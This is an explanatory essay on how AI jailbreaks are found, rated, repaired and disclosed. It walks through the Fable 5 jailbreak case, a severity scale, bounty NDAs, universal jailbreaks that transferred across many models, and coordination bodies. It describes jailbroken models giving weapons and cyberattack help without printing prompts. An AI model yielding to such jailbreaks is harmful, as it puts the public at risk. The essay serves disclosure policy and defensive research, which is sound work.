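Very few people could check any of this. Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic had chosen her, though she said it was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). Just Security noted that the government initially published neither its order nor its reasons. For the first few days, the public had to rely on anonymous officials, Moussouris, and Anthropic, which had lost its best product.

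Dozens of security specialists nevertheless signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. The signatories could judge this from their own work with other models, but by Moussouris's account they had not read the report, so they could not judge whether the Amazon technique worked beyond the examples in it.

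A body that neither side had chosen could also have helped them without publishing the report. It could have read the report, tried the technique on difficult flaws and announced the results without explaining how the technique worked. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch and could probably have done this in a few days.

Keeping the report private did not keep the technique secret either. By 15 June, Moussouris's post and the press coverage had described it closely enough for anyone to try. Fable 5 was already offline, so attackers could not use the description against it, but bringing the model back required a fix that would work even though the technique was public.

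### A repair that leaves the ability in place

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's output and blocks anything that looks dangerous. According to the company, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, the model may reveal some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

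A patch to Ana's document reader makes her specially built file fail every time. Fable 5, however, can still do whatever the Amazon researchers got it to do, and the classifier is only meant to detect requests for it. If 1 percent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would resemble one another, and Anthropic could notice and ban a user who kept trying. The 99 percent figure is also specific to the technique in the report, and another way of asking might succeed more often.

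In other respects, the model was easier to fix than software that customers must patch themselves. Anthropic runs it on servers it controls, so the fix protected every user as soon as the model came back online, whereas a hospital might leave a patch uninstalled for months. Attackers also couldn't compare old and new copies of the model to see what had changed. They could send requests and see which ones failed, but Anthropic could monitor those requests.

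The main drawback of the new classifier is that it flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Even a small increase matters, because harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. If people send a million harmless requests and 100 malicious ones a day, a classifier that blocks 99 percent of the malicious requests and half a percent of the harmless ones will block 99 malicious requests and 5,000 harmless ones.

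Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would make the model worse for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that it had. She wrote that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, and that a flaw does not disappear because a model refuses to find it. She has a good case, especially since Anthropic said that Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, could find the flaws in the Amazon report. The fix gave very little protection for flaws that easy to find, so it was worthwhile only if the technique might also have worked on harder ones, which Anthropic denied.

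But the company could not easily have refused the repair while its models were offline. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. By October, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals more freedom, while its public models still blocked most security work.

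### A scale for severity

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the two sides had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it had worked on with Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

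| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | How many different targets and kinds of attack it works on |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique |

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. The grader scores capability gain first, because a zero there makes the jailbreak CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Even a technique that works every time on every target is harmless if it produces only what a free scanner already provides.

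The calculated level is a floor, so graders may raise it but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique had found one severe flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak would take a long time to fix. A floor makes sense when a company grades jailbreaks of its own models, because the company cannot lower an embarrassing result, though it can still give low scores on the axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but want independent experts to be able to check the grading, because AI companies have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is.

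The scale alone would not have settled the June argument. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new, so it would presumably have been rated CJS-0. If it instead gave them the full abilities of Mythos 5, its capability gain would have been at or near the maximum of 4. But both sides would at least have known that they disagreed about capability gain, and that a test on hard flaws could resolve the disagreement.

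### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw that became public on 9 December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in early December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems and received a severe rating. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw in the same code today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

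This matches Swire's idea that the harm in a disclosure depends on how much attackers learn from it. It also means a jailbreak's rating can fall even if no one fixes it. If the AI Security Institute is right that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind, a jailbreak that is severe at launch could be trivial by the following spring.

The scale measures what the jailbreak adds, not how dangerous the flaw is. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell on 10 December 2021 would have added almost nothing because the flaw was already in the news, even though most of the affected systems were still open to attack.

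Knowing what attackers can already do is also difficult. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba had already reported Log4Shell privately to Apache, so a model that found it in early December would have been second, but hardly anyone outside the two organizations would have known. Another problem arises if several companies release similar models. If jailbreaking either of two models reveals the same difficult flaw, each company could count the other's model as an existing tool and score its own jailbreak at zero. To prevent this, graders would need to count a model as an existing tool only for what it does without a jailbreak.

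### Points for keeping quiet

On the discoverability axis, a technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle step for techniques that testers could find with standard effort. A technique scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

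If a technique takes months of specialist work to find, that is a real obstacle to other people. A reporter's silence prevents leaks from that reporter but does not stop others from finding the technique themselves. Suppose 1,000 people are trying to jailbreak a new model, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular technique in a given month. The chance that at least one of them finds it that month is about 86 percent, whether or not the first finder has told anybody. The PHP flaw also had a trustworthy first reporter, and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day.

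The Amazon technique is hard to score on this axis. Amazon was a trusted reporter and had not published its finding, so the technique could have scored zero on 11 June. But the technique was also simple, which suggests a full score. If Fox Business was right that five other companies had also found the workaround, a score of zero would have been wrong within three days of the launch. CyberScoop also mentions reports of a separate researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in its first days.

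A score that is too low could delay a repair, because Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. Graders can raise the final level to correct for this, but only if they suspect that other people know the technique, and those people have good reason to hide it. It would be safer to score a technique by how hard it is to find. The company could ask a few skilled testers who have not seen the report to attack the same safeguard for a week. If one of them finds the same technique, it should not score zero just because the first reporter kept it secret.

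## How jailbreaks are reported, and who may publish them

Amazon could report the jailbreak it found directly to Anthropic, and its chief executive could mention it to the White House, but most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts. In August 2026, only two of the leading AI companies had a formal way to report jailbreaks, and finders had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reporting the most dangerous kinds. Software makers gave up that much control over people who find flaws years ago. Whether AI companies should do the same depends on how closely a jailbreak resembles a software flaw.

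### What would count as a patch?

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should adopt coordinated disclosure and, if so, whom they should tell and how long they should wait before publishing. They also asked what would count as a patch for an AI system, and whether private notice might be unnecessary if everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until somebody proves them secure.

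Two years later, Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply borrowing the conclusions of the software debate. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the maker can write a patch and send it out cheaply. Where no good fix exists, or the fix spreads slowly, publication helps defenders less but still helps attackers just as much. For instance, if criminals use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone, no update will stop people from trusting voices they recognise.

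A jailbreak of a model that runs on its maker's servers is easier to deal with, because the maker can add a filter and protect everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a public warning helps less than it does with software, because the person using the model is the attacker. As with DNA screening, the people in danger have nothing to patch or switch off.

A filter isn't a permanent fix either. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof about the limits of AI security that extends the reasoning Kurt Gödel used to show that mathematics can never be complete. Its researcher Apostol Vassilev concluded that nobody can patch a language model once and expect it to stay safe. According to NIST, he recommended constant testing, continuous updates and preparations for quick recovery, to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

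Making jailbreaks harder is a more modest aim than removing a flaw, but companies can make progress towards it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model could still be jailbroken, though the effort required varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

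Publishing a jailbreak saves a skilled attacker the time needed to find one, which might be ten minutes for a weakly protected model and seven hours for a better protected one. In the seven-hour case, publication also helps people who could never have found the jailbreak themselves. So the better a company's safeguards are, the more harm a published jailbreak can do, at least until the company blocks it.

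### The case for publishing in 2023

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the best-known example of researchers notifying AI companies and then publishing in full. They developed attack prompts on open-weight models and found that the prompts also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT.

The researchers said they published everything because the techniques were straightforward, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would have found them eventually. Jailbreaks written by hand were already circulating widely, so they thought one more paper would do little additional harm for the time being. They also wanted people to understand the risk before language models started taking actions on their own. They expected the companies to block some of the exact prompts in the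 paper, but said it was unclear how, or whether, anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

This was a sensible judgement in 2023, when an attacker could learn little from a jailbroken model that a search engine could not provide. But it depended on that fact, and the researchers expected the risks to grow. Publishing a jailbreak is riskier when the model can write working exploits, even if the jailbreak is just as easy to find. Their private notice also helped less than it would have for a software flaw, because it gave the companies time to block particular prompts but left the underlying weakness in place.

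### Where a finder can go

Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found several universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave, who runs the safety non-profit FAR.AI, surveyed the reporting channels in August 2026. They have an interest in the result, since better channels would help people who do their kind of work, but they also have more experience of trying to use the existing channels than almost anyone else. The table is based on their survey.

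| Company | Where a jailbreak can go | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Acceptance by the company and an NDA |
| Anthropic | Bounty for the same risks | Acceptance by the company and an NDA |
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No NDA and no payment |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
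| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | None stated |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme for security flaws | |

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks does not require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer from revealing what they found. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic set up the programme after the government order that took Fable 5 offline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why it is so much more open than the company's programme for weapons. That is plausible, but the danger of the reports themselves better explains some of the difference. Researchers can often demonstrate a cyber jailbreak on a harmless test program, while a convincing report about a chemical weapon may contain instructions for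 making one.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Smaller companies are no better prepared. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists kept by the research firm Gartner. It found that 96 of them, or 36 percent, had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies accepted reports about ways of copying a model 90 percent of the time, but reports about jailbreaks only 27 percent of the time. Since only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, at most 13 of the 264 accepted reports about jailbreaks.

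Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving these companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws. A company might act on a report that its policy excludes, but a finder deciding whether a report is worth writing has only the policy to judge by.

### Google's objection

Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it leaves them out and prefers reports made through the product itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback tools, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but have nowhere to describe the method that produced it and send no acknowledgement. The legal form states that filling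 it in does not guarantee any action.

Both sides are partly right. A company can block a particular technique quickly, as the repair of Fable 5 showed, and still need years to make its models hard to jailbreak in general. But the longer the general repair takes, the more the company needs to know which techniques work in the meantime. It can reasonably decline to promise a complete fix within 90 days, but it still needs an address for reports.

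Google could make a stronger argument based on volume. If a skilled person can find a new jailbreak in ten minutes, a company that paid for each one would end up paying for thousands of variations on the same trick, and its staff would spend their time sorting them. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already have this problem with AI-generated reports. A company can reduce the number of reports by accepting only jailbreaks that work across many requests or help with severely harmful tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic do roughly that in their bounties.

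Fear of liability may be another, less respectable reason for silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that companies might avoid recording risks because the records could help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting AI companies' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, as any company would, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. OpenAI is also one of the two that run a bounty.

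### Paid to keep quiet

The two bounty contracts are much stricter than an embargo because they have no end date. Anthropic's contract forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's restriction covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Under a contract like these, Ana would have needed the document company's permission to warn the two other firms whose products contained the same code, and the company could still have forbidden her to mention the flaw ten years after the patch.

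Some secrecy about jailbreaks is reasonable. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent may still work on other models after the first company has blocked it, and the answer remains dangerous even if the prompt stops working. But neither risk explains why a finder should be forbidden to say, after the repair, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took four months to deal with it. Keeping that quiet protects the company's reputation and removes the pressure that Schneier and Weld Pond thought had made software companies repair flaws at all.

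Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". One reason is money. Another is that people outside the bounties have, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. Some people in that position post it on X. Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid legitimate channels may tempt finders to sell their jailbreaks.

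### Pliny holds one back

Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous researcher, is the best-known person who posts jailbreaks. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models, and a $500,000 contest for people who found new risks in them. Pliny published a jailbreak for them almost at once. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) noted that this probably hurt Pliny's chances of a prize.

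In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and, unusually, withheld it. Other people cannot test a prompt they have not seen, so they must judge such a claim largely by the finder's record. Withholding the prompt keeps it from people who would only copy it. But unless the affected companies receive it, their models remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

That person may not take long. In September 2025 Barton-Cooper discovered that two or three hours' work could turn a prompt from a research tool he was building into a universal jailbreak. Every element was already public. Pliny later published a jailbreak that relied on similar ideas, which the two had reached independently. Herr and colleagues measured this kind of rediscovery in software, and it is probably more common with jailbreaks, because thousands of people can try them without knowing how to program.

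Barton-Cooper eventually tested his prompt on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. On the nine most vulnerable models, it worked on 84 to 100 percent of the requests. Three newer Anthropic models refused every request. He had started reporting it to the companies in September 2025. Some dealt with the problem, and others later released new models that still had it.

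He then published the test results with only a general description of the prompt. Affected companies and government AI institutes can apply for the full account by giving their name, organisation and intended use. IBBIS asks for almost exactly the same information from people who want the withheld DNA-screening data. IBBIS has a committee and an endowment, but he had to decide alone how much was safe to publish, and he said he was unsure.

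Unlike a bounty or a post on X, his approach lets the public compare companies without revealing the attack. FAR.AI did this on a larger scale in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI's software recombined known techniques into a vast range of attacks and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost of finding one varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

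In 2001 software makers could dismiss a flaw as "theoretical" if the finder withheld the details. A price measured the same way for every company is harder to dismiss. It covers only attacks built from known parts, though, and somebody has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Naming the weakest model also tells attackers which one to choose, but they could easily find that out for themselves, while most customers could not.

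MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, is more cautious. Its test of 39 models found that 35 got lower safety grades under attack, but it published neither the attacks nor the names attached to the results. MLCommons says that keeping the attacks secret follows cybersecurity norms, but the norm in software is to keep an attack secret only until a fix is out. A benchmark also has its own reason for secrecy, because companies that knew the questions could train their models to pass.

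### One report for many companies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes straight away. NDAs should cover prompts and harmful outputs, but finders should be free to inform governments and other affected companies, and to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Companies should publish the rubric they use to judge severity and allow appeals to an independent expert. They should also keep reporting channels open all year and regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another.

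The industry has made a little progress on rating severity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a common rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to the scores that software flaws receive and reported that the ratings depend on the capability gained, the scope and the ease of use, much like the scale Anthropic had drafted in July. A common scale would stop one company from treating as trivial what another treats as an emergency. But a technique needs a separate rating for each model it affects, because a prompt that is severe when used on a model able to write new exploits may produce nothing of value on a small, old one.

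Reporting a jailbreak to ten companies is currently tedious. Longpre and Appel wrote in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several are affected. They proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports on. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could mean filling in forms for a day or more. *FLARE-AI* (2026) audited 12 reporting systems and found that organisations rarely share the reports they receive.

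FLARE-AI, a website that opened on 1 July 2026, is meant to replace those forms with a single one. The finder answers at least six questions and chooses the report's recipients from a list that the site generates based on what the flaw affects. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, the coordination centre that has handled software flaws since the Morris worm. CERT/CC's experts will review each report and, if it merits the effort, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give the flaw a reference number and publish a note about it.

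At its launch the site was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. The harder problem is what happens after a report is delivered, and CERT/CC already had some experience of that. In 2025 two people reported jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on many companies' models. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven of those. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March and published 50 days later. Meta had 38 days' notice, and X, which then ran the Grok model's service, had 17.

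CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) states that various companies had responded and changed their services. However, it lists seven companies and had received a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture and promised to keep improving. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, so the companies may have had more urgent work. Still, the case shows that a coordinator can send a report to every company but cannot make them answer it.

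Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a new clearinghouse that would do more. It would check who submitters are, grade reports by a standard rubric, notify companies and governments together under a short embargo, and pay finders from a fund supplied by the companies. It would then help finders publish and release figures on how long each company took to handle reports. Those figures could create some of the pressure on companies that CERT/CC lacked in 2025. However, the clearinghouse would still depend on money from the companies it embarrasses, and they could stop paying.

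A clearinghouse that charges for access would avoid that dependence but create another. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws that Mozilla started, already passes jailbreaks to the makers of the affected models. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 61 public reports and 601 hidden ones, and offers paying customers "hundreds of days of early access". Some customers need the reports to protect products built on those models. But a business that sells early access earns more the longer the public has to wait. Saini makes a similar complaint in *AI Openness* about private clearinghouses for software flaws, whose subscribers receive repairs before everyone else. One example is Athena, launched in June 2026 by Chainguard, which later broke the PHP embargo.

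### Models that nobody can recall

All these proposals depend on the company being able to act on the report it receives. Many of the models that Barton-Cooper's prompt worked on were open-weight, and Davies reported that such models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without the filters that a company would add on its own servers, and an attacker has no reason to install a safer version.

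| Proposal | Model on its maker's servers | Model people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower NDA | The finder can warn other makers | The maker can improve only later versions |
| Public severity rubric | Shows which repairs are urgent | Shows how much a finder should leave out |
| Notice to every affected company | Each can add a filter | Firms that host the model can add one |
| Embargo until a fix | Publication follows the repair | The wait has no natural end |

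The third row is useful because most people don't own the computers needed to run a large open-weight model. They rent access from a hosting company, which can filter requests. FLARE-AI can send reports to hosting platforms as well as developers. Filtering would stop many people who know only how to paste a prompt, though not a spy agency or a well-funded criminal gang.

Of the software disclosure rules, the embargo fits jailbreaks worst. Suppose a jailbreak affects ten companies' models, and each company has an 80 percent chance of blocking it within 90 days. The chance that all ten are ready on day 90 is only about 11 percent. If one of the models is open-weight, there will never be a day when every copy is safe. A coordinator who waits for that day will never publish, but publishing the full prompt on schedule permanently gives attackers a working tool against at least one model.

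A fixed deadline can still work if it applies to information other than the prompt. On day 90 the coordinator could publish which models were affected, how severe the result was and which companies had dealt with it, but withhold the prompt. Companies would face the same threat of exposure that made Project Zero's deadline effective. Researchers who build defences could still get the prompt through managed access. Kerckhoffs would have objected to a permanent secret, but this one would need to last only while the vulnerable model was among the most capable an attacker could get.

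A private report helps the makers of open-weight models most before the release, while they can still change what people will download. OpenAI opened its contest for GPT-OSS on the day it released the models. The winners' findings could improve the next model, but not the copies people had already downloaded.
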